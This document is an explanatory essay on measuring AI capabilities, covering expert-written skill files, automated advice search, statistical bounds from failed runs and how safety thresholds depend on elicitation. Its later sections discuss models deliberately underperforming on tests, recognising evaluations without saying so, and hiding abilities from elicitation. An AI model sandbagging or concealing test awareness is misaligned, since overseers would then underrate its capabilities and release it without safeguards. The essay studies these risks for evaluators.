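An evaluator who picks the best page and reports its score will typically claim a gain of 10 points that doesn't exist. The best score would average about 35 percent with 200 tasks per page, and about 46 percent with 100 pages and 50 tasks each. The inflation is smaller if the evaluator tests all the pages on the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises every score. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten averages about 37 percent.

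Testing the winning page on a fresh set of tasks removes the effect, and its expected score is 30 percent again. Choosing among pages is still worthwhile if some really are better.

Choosing tasks can distort a result even more than choosing prompts. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers measure the effect of tools and skill files, Zhang (2026) describes a study that kept only the combinations of task and model in which the files had helped. The study didn't report whether it used separate runs to choose the combinations and to measure the gain. As an extreme example, suppose the files do nothing and every run has a 50 percent chance of passing. If a researcher keeps only the combinations in which the run with the file passed and the run without it failed, those runs show a gain of 100 points, even though new runs of the same combinations would show an average gain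 of zero.

An agent can also bias a comparison by choosing when to use a skill. Zhang discusses a study by Cho and Park in which runs that retrieved a skill succeeded more often than runs that didn't. But on the tasks where the agent had retrieved a skill, it did better with skills turned off. The agent apparently retrieved skills on easier tasks, so the difference in success between the two groups of runs mostly reflected task difficulty.

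### Controls for the expert's contribution

Any long, well-organised text in the prompt may change how a model works, so an evaluator can check whether the content of the guidance matters by replacing it with unrelated text of the same length. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, ran this test on 56 data-science tasks with nine model configurations. The models passed 68.3 percent of the tasks without a skill file, 67.5 percent with a file about the relevant kind of data work, and 66.9 percent with a file of the same length about setting up office supplies. The pass rates with the two files differed by 0.6 percentage points (95 percent interval −2.2 to 3.4), so there is no sign that the content helped. A model wrote the data-science files without human editing, and Huang didn't test a file by an expert, so the study doesn't show whether good guidance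 would have raised scores on these tasks.

*SkillCenter* (2026) reports a similar result for a large library of skills. Files retrieved by keyword never did better than irrelevant files of the same length. In a separate test, giving the model the single file it needed was decisive only when the model lacked the knowledge. Some of those tasks depended on conventions found only in the file, so failing without it is not evidence of inability. Passing with the file shows that the model can apply a rule it has just read, which would be useful to know for a laboratory with its own house rules.

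*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of a skill for writing code, argues that researchers should by default compare guidance with filler text of equal length, because if the gain disappears in that comparison, the content didn't cause it. The study also used a version that kept the skill's labels without the full content. Huang points out that unrelated text isn't completely neutral, because irrelevant instructions can also change a model's behaviour. It therefore makes sense to keep the plain prompt as a third condition.

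Guidance can also raise a score by making the model work longer. Zhang cites work by Hajimiri and colleagues on web agents, in which the gain from adding skills could disappear when the agent without them got 15 steps instead of 10. In the assay example, the evaluator should check how many tokens the model uses with the chemists' page and let it use as many without the page.

A strategy for one task instance usually fails on held-out tasks of the same class. For example, advice about the 2.0 standard in one batch is useless or harmful in the next. Merlin-Bench is unusual because its software can generate new versions of a task with the same hidden structure. An Expert hint would still work on those versions but not on a task with a different structure, so the result would apply only to a very narrow class of tasks.

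The chemists can find out what reading the transcripts adds by writing one page before they see any failures and another afterwards. Shu and colleagues used this kind of control in a separate experiment, where a model wrote study guides with and without access to earlier attempts.

Giving a weaker model the same guidance can help show how much of the performance comes from the guidance. The table gives two invented outcomes for the held-out assay tasks.

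| | Without the page (%) | With the page (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 40 | 50 |
| Weaker model, outcome A | 10 | 48 |
| Weaker model, outcome B | 10 | 14 |

In outcome A, the page is close to a recipe, so a score of 50 percent with it is poor evidence that the tested model has a specialist's skill, though it may. In outcome B, the tested model contributes something the weaker one lacks, perhaps the judgment to recognise when the procedure doesn't fit. The evaluator would have to read the weaker model's transcripts before concluding this, because the weaker model may have failed for an unrelated reason. In SkillsBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite didn't open the files in more than half of its runs.

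Instead of using a weaker model, the evaluator could give the page to a person who is good with spreadsheets but has never studied chemistry. If she passes as many tasks as the model being evaluated, following the page doesn't require training in chemistry.

Comparisons with human experts should give the model and the experts equal help. Chemists who have worked in the laboratory for years know its manuals and house rules, so they have an advantage over a model that has only the default prompt, but a model with the page of guidance has an advantage over chemists from another laboratory who have never seen it. A fair test would give those outside chemists the same page, tools and time as the model, and would also test both without the page to see how much each gains from it.

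## Whether automated methods or stronger models can replace the expert

The chemists in the assay example read nearly 700 pages of transcripts and wrote one page of advice. A language model can do both jobs faster and more cheaply. If its advice works as well as theirs, an evaluator without a chemist has little excuse for reporting the default score as the limit of the model being tested. So far, the results depend heavily on what information the advising model has when it writes the advice.

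### Advice written without feedback

Li and colleagues tested the simplest version on three of SkillsBench's model-harness combinations. An agent read the task's instructions, explored the working environment and wrote skill files, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task in a new session with only those files. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Model | Harness | No files | Model's own files | Human-written files |
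|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The models did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse with their own files than with none. A few of the runs with their own files are missing, but even if they all count as failures, they explain at most 3 points of Gemini's loss and about 1 point for the other two models. Claude also had a higher reasoning setting when it used its own files, which should have helped it.

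Li and colleagues looked for causes in a small set of transcripts, chosen because results differed sharply between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the files. In Claude Code, where the two sessions shared one environment, writing the files could take up the whole run. On one task, the first agent had already exported a 3D model correctly but left the export in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything.

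When agents did use the files, they sometimes followed mistakes that the model had stated confidently. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model wrote that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and supplied a script that converted them. Both runs gave a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although every other step was correct. The human-written file for this task contains a warning against assuming millimetres. However, Li and colleagues later changed the grader to accept millimetres too, so the task may have been ambiguous. The clearest success came from leakage, because the model had listed the faulty parts of an app and every element that the grader checks.

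These causes don't fully explain the losses. If the Codex and Gemini agents didn't open the files, the files can't have misled them, and the agents should have scored about as well as they did without files. Either the chosen transcripts are unrepresentative or something else about the setup lowered the scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the files didn't help, but weaker evidence that a model's own advice does harm. Jiang and colleagues report an average loss of only 1.3 points in an earlier version of SkillsBench.

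In FinSkillBench, files that the models wrote for themselves made almost no difference, although the models opened them in 97.7 percent of runs. Bek and colleagues report that the mean score rose from 0.366 to 0.371 with these files (95 percent interval for the gain −0.002 to 0.011), while human-written files raised it by 0.162. The median run used about 40,000 tokens instead of 20,000, and writing the files took up some of the 12 turns each agent had. These agents also lacked the finance tools, as did the agents without files, so the quality of the advice was not their only disadvantage.

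In both benchmarks, the model wrote its advice before it had attempted the task or seen a grade, whereas the chemists knew which attempts had failed and what the right answers were. A model that doesn't weight its calibration line probably won't put that instruction in a file either.

### Advice written from earlier attempts

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models some of that information. Six models each attempted half of the tasks in five domains, including spreadsheets, web search and software. Either the same model or a different one then read the transcripts, knowing which attempts had succeeded. It listed what had worked and what had gone wrong in each, and merged the lists into a skill file. The model that had made the attempts then tried the other half of the tasks with the file in its prompt, so it couldn't overlook the advice.

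The files raised scores in 75 percent of the 150 combinations of writer, user and domain, and lowered them in 25 percent. The average gain across all combinations was about 2.3 points, much less than the gain from human-written files in SkillsBench. But the tasks differ, and the SkillsBench reviewers had selected tasks on which files helped. Huang and colleagues didn't test human-written files on their own tasks.

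They also found that the model that scores highest without help doesn't always write the most helpful guidance files. GPT-5.4 had the highest unaided score on spreadsheet tasks, but its files raised scores by only 1.7 points on average, compared with 5.9 for files by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model. GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points from its own file and 14.7 from Flash-Lite's. It therefore makes sense to have several models write files, as long as the evaluator measures the best file on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

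Another option is to let a stronger model do the task first. *Learning by Doing* (2026), a paper about a product called Zep Agent Skills, describes files compiled from a stronger model's runs after a checker confirmed the results. Weaker models passed more tasks with the files than without them in all 26 comparisons. On one benchmark, all three models did better with the files at the lowest reasoning setting than without them at the highest, though the files also came with a longer prompt and an extra tool. This method can replace an expert when the evaluator is testing a small model. It can't help with tasks that no model has solved yet, which are the ones people are most likely to claim AI can't do.

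### A search that revises its own advice

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, describe an automated version of the chemists' whole procedure. An optimiser, which is an agent running on the same model as the one it is trying to help, starts from a skill file with only generic instructions and repeats six steps:

1. It reads an archive of earlier versions of the file, with their scores and the reasons for past decisions.
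2. It has the task agent attempt the training tasks with the current file, then reads the transcripts and diagnoses the failures.
3. It writes one or two revised files. For each, it records the evidence for the change, the effect it expects and a result that would prove it wrong.
4. It tests the revised files on validation tasks and adds them to the archive.
5. A separate reviewing agent, which hasn't seen the optimiser's reasoning, rejects any revision that changes nothing of substance, that the task agent never opens or that is unusable.
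6. The optimiser chooses which version to continue from, or stops. It can write at most four revised files.

These steps are also written in a skill file, so Tao and colleagues first have the optimiser improve its own instructions in the same way. In one case, it had twice accepted a revision even though the same error remained. It added a rule to check the new transcripts for progress on the error whenever a revision only ties with the previous version. It later accepted 54 percent of such ties, down from 83 percent.

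They tested the method on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna in Codex, and ran each task five times.

| Source of the skill files | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Skill∞ | 60.7 |
| Human-written | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ without first improving its own instructions | 55.9 |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimiser | 54.5 |
| No files | 45.5 |
| The model's own files, written without feedback | 42.9 |

Skill∞'s 4.3-point lead over human-written files comes largely from five mathematics tasks, where its pass rate was 92 percent, against 40 percent for the human files. Without those tasks, the lead shrinks to about 1.3 points. The human files were ahead in cybersecurity (68.6 against 51.4 percent), natural science (67.1 against 57.1) and finance (37.8 against 26.7), which together contain 30 tasks. Their advantage was not stable in these fields, where specialists might expect to be hardest to replace. Tao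 and colleagues repeated the comparison once with another model and once with another harness, and Skill∞ led overall both times. The human files stayed ahead in natural science, by less than 3 points, while in cybersecurity and finance each side led once.

In the main comparison, Luna never passed 19 of the tasks, either without files or with human-written ones. With files from Skill∞, it passed 30.5 percent of runs on these tasks. An evaluator who stopped after trying expert guidance would have underestimated the model, unless the new files gave away too much. Evaluators should try both methods if they can, because Skill∞ reached only 29.2 percent on another group of tasks, which Luna passed at least 40 percent of the time with human-written files and never without any.

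More searching might raise the scores further. On a subset of tasks where the method had already worked well, Luna passed 12.5 percent of runs without a file, 47.5 percent after one revision, and 82.5 percent when the optimiser could write up to eight revisions. Optimising one file took about 8.7 million input tokens on average, most of them repeated text that the provider had stored.

### What the search has to know

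Skill∞ had much more information than the people who wrote the SkillsBench files. Its optimiser is instructed to read the source code of the training tasks' tests and can also consult the tasks' reference solutions. The human contributors wrote their files independently of the tasks.

One task shows how useful this access is. The agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene, and it got all 60 individual parts right but failed on the combined ones. The optimiser read the program that had generated the correct answers and found that it assigns each part to the nearest named group. It added that rule and an export script to the file. The agent failed every test run with the original file and passed all five with the new one. A specialist might well have written the same rule if she had seen that program.

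So the 4.3-point lead doesn't show that the optimiser gives better advice than a specialist in the same position. To test that, researchers would have to give specialists the same transcripts, tests and solutions, and let them revise their files as often. The similarity between the training tasks and the test tasks also matters, because Skill∞ writes a separate file for each test task. If the tasks are nearly the same, the file may be closer to a strategy for a single task than to a procedure for a class of tasks.

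Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method only works where software can score the results reliably. It would suit the drug assay, since the laboratory can prepare samples with known concentrations. It wouldn't suit a treatment plan that only a physician can judge, unless she graded each of the many attempts the search needs. Even in SkillsBench, people wrote the tests and the reference solutions. The search replaces the expert who writes the advice, but it still relies on someone who knew what a correct result looks like. If that person made a mistake in the grader, the search will probably produce advice that scores well because of the mistake.

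### Advice drawn from examples of expert work

Experts often have tacit knowledge, which they can't easily put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to extract it from examples. They gave 320 short conversations to GPT-4o. In each, a child makes a mistake in mathematics, and the conversation comes with one reply by a novice tutor and another by an expert. The model wrote down the steps that experts seemed to follow. Cho and colleagues compared these steps with a three-step framework that other researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors.

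GPT-4o then replied to 122 new mistakes with each set of advice and graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Compared with no advice, the interview framework raised the average score by 0.47 points and the steps drawn from examples raised it by 0.72. The difference of 0.25 is statistically significant. In a second experiment, people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote the replies, with about 90 people for each kind of advice. Those who had the steps came 0.52 points closer to the experts' scores than those who had the framework.

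The model's steps beat the framework mostly on tone. They have the tutor acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the framework lists encouragement among many options. The steps' advantage in usefulness wasn't significant in either experiment. When Cho and colleagues made GPT-4o write its advice in three steps too, its lead over the framework was no longer significant, so the format may explain part of the result. General tutoring tips from two university websites did about as well overall as the steps drawn from examples, though the tips scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness.

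The grading is another reason for caution. The experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than replies GPT-4o wrote without any advice. Either expertise makes almost no difference to these replies, or the scale doesn't measure much of what makes a tutor good. Eight experienced tutors graded a sample, and their scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a rank correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether children learned more. The main results held when Cho and colleagues used newer Claude models. However, Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did worse with its own advice than with the framework.

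The paper's title claims more than its results support, but the method could be useful to evaluators. The experts still had to write hundreds of replies, so the model only replaced the work of explaining them. A busy chemist may find it easier to process twenty batches as she normally would than to write a guide, and a model can draft the guide from her records. Twenty batches could be too few, though. In the tutoring study, one to three examples gave unstable results, and the scores levelled off only with more.

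Sometimes experts have already published what the model needs. *MMG2Skill* (2026) turned public guides into skill files and raised scores in all 18 combinations of model and domain. In one game task, agents had bamboo and needed to make sticks. Without a skill file, they followed the recipe for making them from wooden planks and searched for wood until they ran out of steps. A file based on a player's guide solved the problem without new work by an expert.

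### Whether stronger models need less help

If better models already contain the knowledge experts would supply, the gain from guidance should shrink as models improve. The SkillsBench results don't show a clear decline. The table sorts the 18 combinations of model and harness by pass rate without files and averages the results in groups of six.

| Group | Without files (%) | Mean gain (points) | Range of gains (points) | Mean normalized gain (%) |
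|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest six | 45.0 | 13.4 | 7.1 to 19.7 | 25 |
| Middle six | 33.2 | 19.2 | 11.5 to 25.7 | 29 |
| Lowest six | 23.5 | 17.2 | 4.1 to 23.3 | 23 |

The strongest group gained somewhat fewer points, but gains varied much more within groups than between them. Across all 18 combinations, the correlation between starting score and gain is about −0.03. It changes to −0.33 without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which often didn't open the files. Chance could easily produce a correlation of that size with 17 combinations. Measurement error also makes the correlation more negative, because a model that scored low by chance without the files will appear to gain more from them.

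Comparisons of models from the same company in the same harness also give mixed results on whether stronger models gain less. Among Claude models, the gain fell from 13.6 points for Sonnet 4.6 to 11.1 for Opus 4.7 and 8.4 for Opus 4.8 as the starting score rose. For OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, the stronger of each company's two models gained more. A stronger model has less to learn from a file, but it may also be better at carrying out a difficult procedure that the file describes.

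Other studies are just as mixed on whether stronger models need less help. *MMG2Skill* found the largest gains where models started with low scores, although GPT-5.5 still gained 6.7 points on games. Huang and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't depend on a model's size or starting score. In FinSkillBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score without files. It gained only 0.125 from them in the first harness, but 0.490 in the second, the most of any model.

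SkillsBench's task selection could be hiding a decline in the gain from expert guidance, because it leaves out much of the work that good models can now do without an expert. A better test would measure the gain for each new generation of models on a fixed, unselected set of tasks. Newer models still benefit, however. GPT-6 Luna gained 10.9 points from human-written files in Tao and colleagues' comparison, so an evaluator can't skip expert guidance just because a model is new.

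## When a failed test supports the claim that a model cannot do something

After an evaluator has repaired the grader, given the model the chemists' page and run an automated search for better advice, the model may still fail one kind of batch every time. The evaluator can eventually say with reason that the model can't handle those batches, but could easily say so too early. For example, GPT-6 Luna passed some SkillsBench tasks only with files from an automated search, not with human-written ones.

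The inference from a failed test to an incapability claim about one model has four premises:

1. The model failed the tasks.
2. The tasks represent the activity that the claim is about.
3. The elicitation was at least as good as the relevant people could manage.
4. The model was not withholding effort.

If all four hold, the model cannot do the activity for those people. The conclusion must specify the people because capability depends on a budget. A model that cannot run the assay for a student who types one request may be able to run it for a drug company with two chemists to spare.

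Each premise needs its own evidence, and extra evidence for one doesn't make up for missing evidence for another. For example, if the prompt is bad, a thousand failures are mostly evidence about the prompt. The first premise needs a fair grader and enough attempts, and the number of attempts can be calculated.

The second premise holds if any model that could do the activity would also pass the test. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, points out that a model that can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol can't necessarily help a user work out why an experiment failed. Batalis is mainly warning against reading too much into good scores, but it's also possible to read too much into bad ones. A model might miss the planted errors and still be useful to someone who describes what went wrong and answers its questions.

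The best test for ruling out a capability covers an easy part of the activity that nobody can skip. Picking the capital of Laos from four options is easier than naming it, as Batalis points out, so a wrong choice is stronger evidence of ignorance than a blank answer to the open question. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly says that some of the company's tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass doesn't establish that it has. The evaluator also has to check that people can't skip the part being tested. If a model can't read an instrument's raw output but every laboratory has software that can, people could still carry out the activity despite the model's failure.

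For the third premise, the evaluator needs to know what field knowledge, money, time and access to the model the relevant people have. The evaluator can then check whether the test matched these resources, using a record of the experts' hours, the prompts they tried and the token limits. The fourth premise needs evidence because a model may deliberately underperform on a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says this can lead a developer to release the model without appropriate safeguards.

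### What a run of failures says about the success rate

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
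| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a model fails all n attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is close to 3/n once n reaches about 30. Ten failures in a row are not decisive, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts in about one in eighteen such tests.

A low success rate can still matter to someone who can try many times. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100. An evaluator who runs 100 attempts therefore has about a 13 percent chance of seeing no successes, and might then conclude that the model can't do the task.

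Suppose an evaluator wants to be 95 percent confident that someone who makes k attempts has at most a 10 percent chance of any success. The number of failures this takes, with no successes, is:

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28k

For someone who can make 100 attempts, that is about 2,800 failures. UK AISI paid about $10 for a run with 50 million tokens, so at that price the test would cost around $28,000 per task. The best of 100 attempts matters only if the person can recognise the one that worked. A hacker usually can, because a successful attack opens the system, but a laboratory with 100 different answers for the same blood sample can't tell which one is right.

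The bound also applies only to the setup that produced the failures. In SkillsBench, agents without a skill file failed the task about hedge fund holdings in all 54 runs, which puts their average success rate across the 18 combinations of model and harness below about 5.4 percent. With the file, the pass rate was 68.5 percent. The two results are consistent because the bound covers only runs without the file. Each combination had only three such runs, so the bound for any one combination is 63 percent.

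Testing more tasks gives better evidence than repeating the same ones. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks and all 100 fail. If the model always solves some tasks of this kind and never solves others, the extra attempts add no information, and the upper bound on the share it can solve is 26 percent, rather than the 3 percent that 100 different tasks would give. If a fault such as a broken tool affects every run, even a thousand failures give almost no evidence about the model.

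Grading errors also loosen the bound. If a grader accepts only half of the correct answers, 100 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, twice the figure in the table.

### When elicitation can bound risk

A score from any one setup is a lower bound on a model's capability, but a claim that the model cannot do something needs an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines what could justify such an upper bound. It defines a capability evaluation as an attempt to find a number that a model's score on some measure of risk won't exceed in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of hidden weaknesses a model plants in a company's code each month. The developer builds a similar or easier task, gets the highest score it can from the model, and extrapolates to the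 real situation.

Elicitation can set two kinds of upper bound on a model's danger. Human-bounding elicitation sets a bound on how much danger a person could get out of a model by prompting it, building software around it or fine-tuning it. The developer employs a group called a red team to attempt the misuse in place of real misusers. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets a bound on how dangerous the model's own behaviour could become when inputs in deployment bring out something the tests didn't.

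For human-bounding elicitation, the argument depends on how the red team compares with the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists likely to act alone. When someone publishes a better way to prompt models, both sides can use it, so the red team keeps its advantage.

Having more testers doesn't make up for missing field knowledge. A hundred software engineers are a poor substitute for a small group with one good chemist, because the prompt that makes the model succeed may be one that no engineer would think to write. A failed test also doesn't support the claim that a model cannot do something if the developer then publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can keep working on it for years and no red team can match everyone in the field. If the model stays on the developer's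 own servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if the results get worse.

Generalization-bounding elicitation is harder to justify. Redwood discusses two methods, prompting a "helpful-only" model and fine-tuning a model for a specific capability.

A helpful-only model is one the developer has trained to follow requests without refusing. To argue that prompting this model is enough to reveal what it can do, the developer lists the ways a model might underperform and shows that helpful-only training removes most of them and that the rest are unlikely. For example, a model may be reluctant to do anything harmful. Helpful-only training will probably remove this reluctance if the model also shows it during that training and the training includes some dangerous tasks. A model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tasks is harder to correct, because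 the training may never include those tasks.

The argument therefore fails if the list is incomplete or if the developer can't show that the remaining behaviours are unlikely. Redwood's examples are deliberate underperformance, aversion to harm and imitation of humans. None of these explains the failure in the laboratory example, where the model followed its instructions but fitted the wrong kind of line. Helpful-only training wouldn't fix this, because the model was already complying. A developer who relies on prompting needs to add missing field conventions to the list and have an expert look for them.

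Redwood also thought that models at the time weren't capable enough to underperform selectively, partly because they could barely reason about such strategies. That is a weaker reason now. IAPS summarises UK AISI results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests. Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for the previous model, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, but developers can no longer assume that it won't recognise one.

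The alternative is to fine-tune the model on tasks like the dangerous one and then measure it on separate tasks. The developer has to show that any underperformance on the test tasks would also appear in training, that the training signal penalises it, and that training then removes it. Each step can fail:

- Ten dangerous tasks, split at random, leave only five for training. If the model underperforms on just one task, and that task is in the test set, the training never touches the problem.
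- Making the training tasks more like the test tasks can teach the model the skill instead of revealing it, much as a detailed enough page of guidance can supply the ability. Making them less alike leaves room for the model to underperform only on the test.
- People may not be able to demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training them to work like the experts might have made them worse.
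- Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Even with many, training may not remove a behaviour that appears only rarely.

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model tries things and training rewards what works, but training can't reward a strategy that the model never tries. Redwood suggests having a person point out the strategy and check that the model follows it. This still relies on expert guidance during training, and it works only if the person knows a good strategy.

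Redwood concludes that how well elicitation works is a "messy empirical question" and describes a way to test it. Researchers build a model that has a known ability but hides it, then see whether an elicitation method recovers it. This test can show only that elicitation recovers abilities researchers already know about, because they can't build a model to hide an ability that nobody has ever seen in a model.

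Evaluators could test the third premise in a similar way, by giving the elicitation team some tasks for which another expert has already found a working setup, without revealing that setup, and counting how often the team finds one. Tao and colleagues' comparison contains a rough version of this test. On a group of tasks where human-written files had helped Luna, it usually failed with files from the automated search. So when that search finds no working setup for a new task, that is weak evidence that none exists.

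### How safety thresholds depend on elicitation

Developers make claims about what a model cannot do when they decide whether it needs safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. If OpenAI underestimates a model, it may release the model without safeguards it would otherwise have required.

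In the framework, OpenAI says it tries to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". It therefore tests with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best harnesses available. If it plans to publish a model's parameters, it should also fine-tune the model, because someone misusing the model could do the same. In Redwood's terms, this is human-bounding elicitation, and it is the right standard for the third premise.

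The framework gives much less detail about how to meet the standard. Its section on evaluation doesn't specify a number of attempts, a budget or how much field expertise the testers need. It calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, and OpenAI promises to take this uncertainty into account. But if a model's scores on automated tests stay below levels that OpenAI set in advance, its Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model hasn't reached High or Critical and recommend no further action. Human experts contribute through "deep dives", such as red-teaming or laboratory studies, which the group can request if it wants more evidence. A model that fails the automated tests because it lacks one convention might never reach an expert who could supply it, unless the levels include a generous margin.

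It is also unclear how much expertise a test should include when the threshold concerns novices. In biology and chemistry, High means that a model gives meaningful help to people with only basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. The test can still include guidance that only a professional could write, because a novice can easily copy it once it is published. A developer should test with any guidance already in circulation and repeat the test when better guidance appears.

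An independent review suggests that OpenAI's framework is not unusual in leaving so much open. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds, the median was 17 percent. Even a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 39 percent on that part.

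Stelling and colleagues object in particular to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. OpenAI's promise to reassess its evaluations "as needed" has the same problem. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company could elicit thoroughly and still score badly. But outsiders need the written details to judge a claim that a model is below a threshold. The wording may also have legal consequences, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

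Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Apollo Research (2026), the code requires evaluations to be of high scientific and technical rigour, and elicitation techniques to minimise the risk of the model deceiving the evaluator. The requirement for rigour bears on all four premises, and the requirement about deception bears on the fourth.

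### "Not reached" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the rule that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because OpenAI could not rule this out. A developer needs all four premises to say that a model has not reached a threshold, but needs only serious doubt about one of them to say that it can't rule the threshold out.

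This default makes sense when results change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level of cybersecurity capability. The later score doesn't prove that the earlier one underestimated GPT-5, because the models differ. But anyone who cited 27 percent as a limit of AI in general would have been wrong within three months.

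OpenAI had rated the models before GPT-6 Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High but not Critical for cyber capability, IT Brief New Zealand reported. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which it was still developing. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. On September 1, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

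The cautious wording mattered in those 25 days because the framework would not have required the extra safeguards if OpenAI had treated Astra as below Critical until it had proof. The Critical threshold covers harm by the model itself as well as by malicious users, so it applies to training and internal use, not just to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that by August 18 OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It also reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the framework's rules on elicitation may change.

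Saying "cannot rule out" also has drawbacks. A developer can say it about almost any strong model, because nobody can try every setup, and safeguards that block attackers also hinder people who defend systems. The phrase is most informative when the developer names the premise in doubt, because readers then know what further testing is needed. If the model failed but no specialist had worked on the prompts, a specialist is needed, whereas if it failed only on tasks that don't resemble a real attack, the tasks need to change.

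### A trial in which novices gained little

Safety tests can also mislead in the other direction, if people assume that anyone with a model can get what an expert gets from it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory of how much models help novices. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know whose they were.

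The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that carries a marker gene. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is far from statistically significant.

This result is no stronger evidence of incapability than a short run of failures. Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. But so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large harm and a large benefit.

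Other measures suggest a modest benefit. On cell culture, 68.8 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4. The 95 percent interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with no effect, but a gain much above 2.6 times is unlikely.

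These models scored well on biology benchmarks, in some cases better than experts. The two results don't contradict each other, because they measure different quantities. An evaluator who uses expert guidance measures how often the model succeeds under the best setup the expert can find. A trial like this one measures the benefit to a person, often called uplift:

uplift = P(person succeeds with the model) − P(person succeeds without it)

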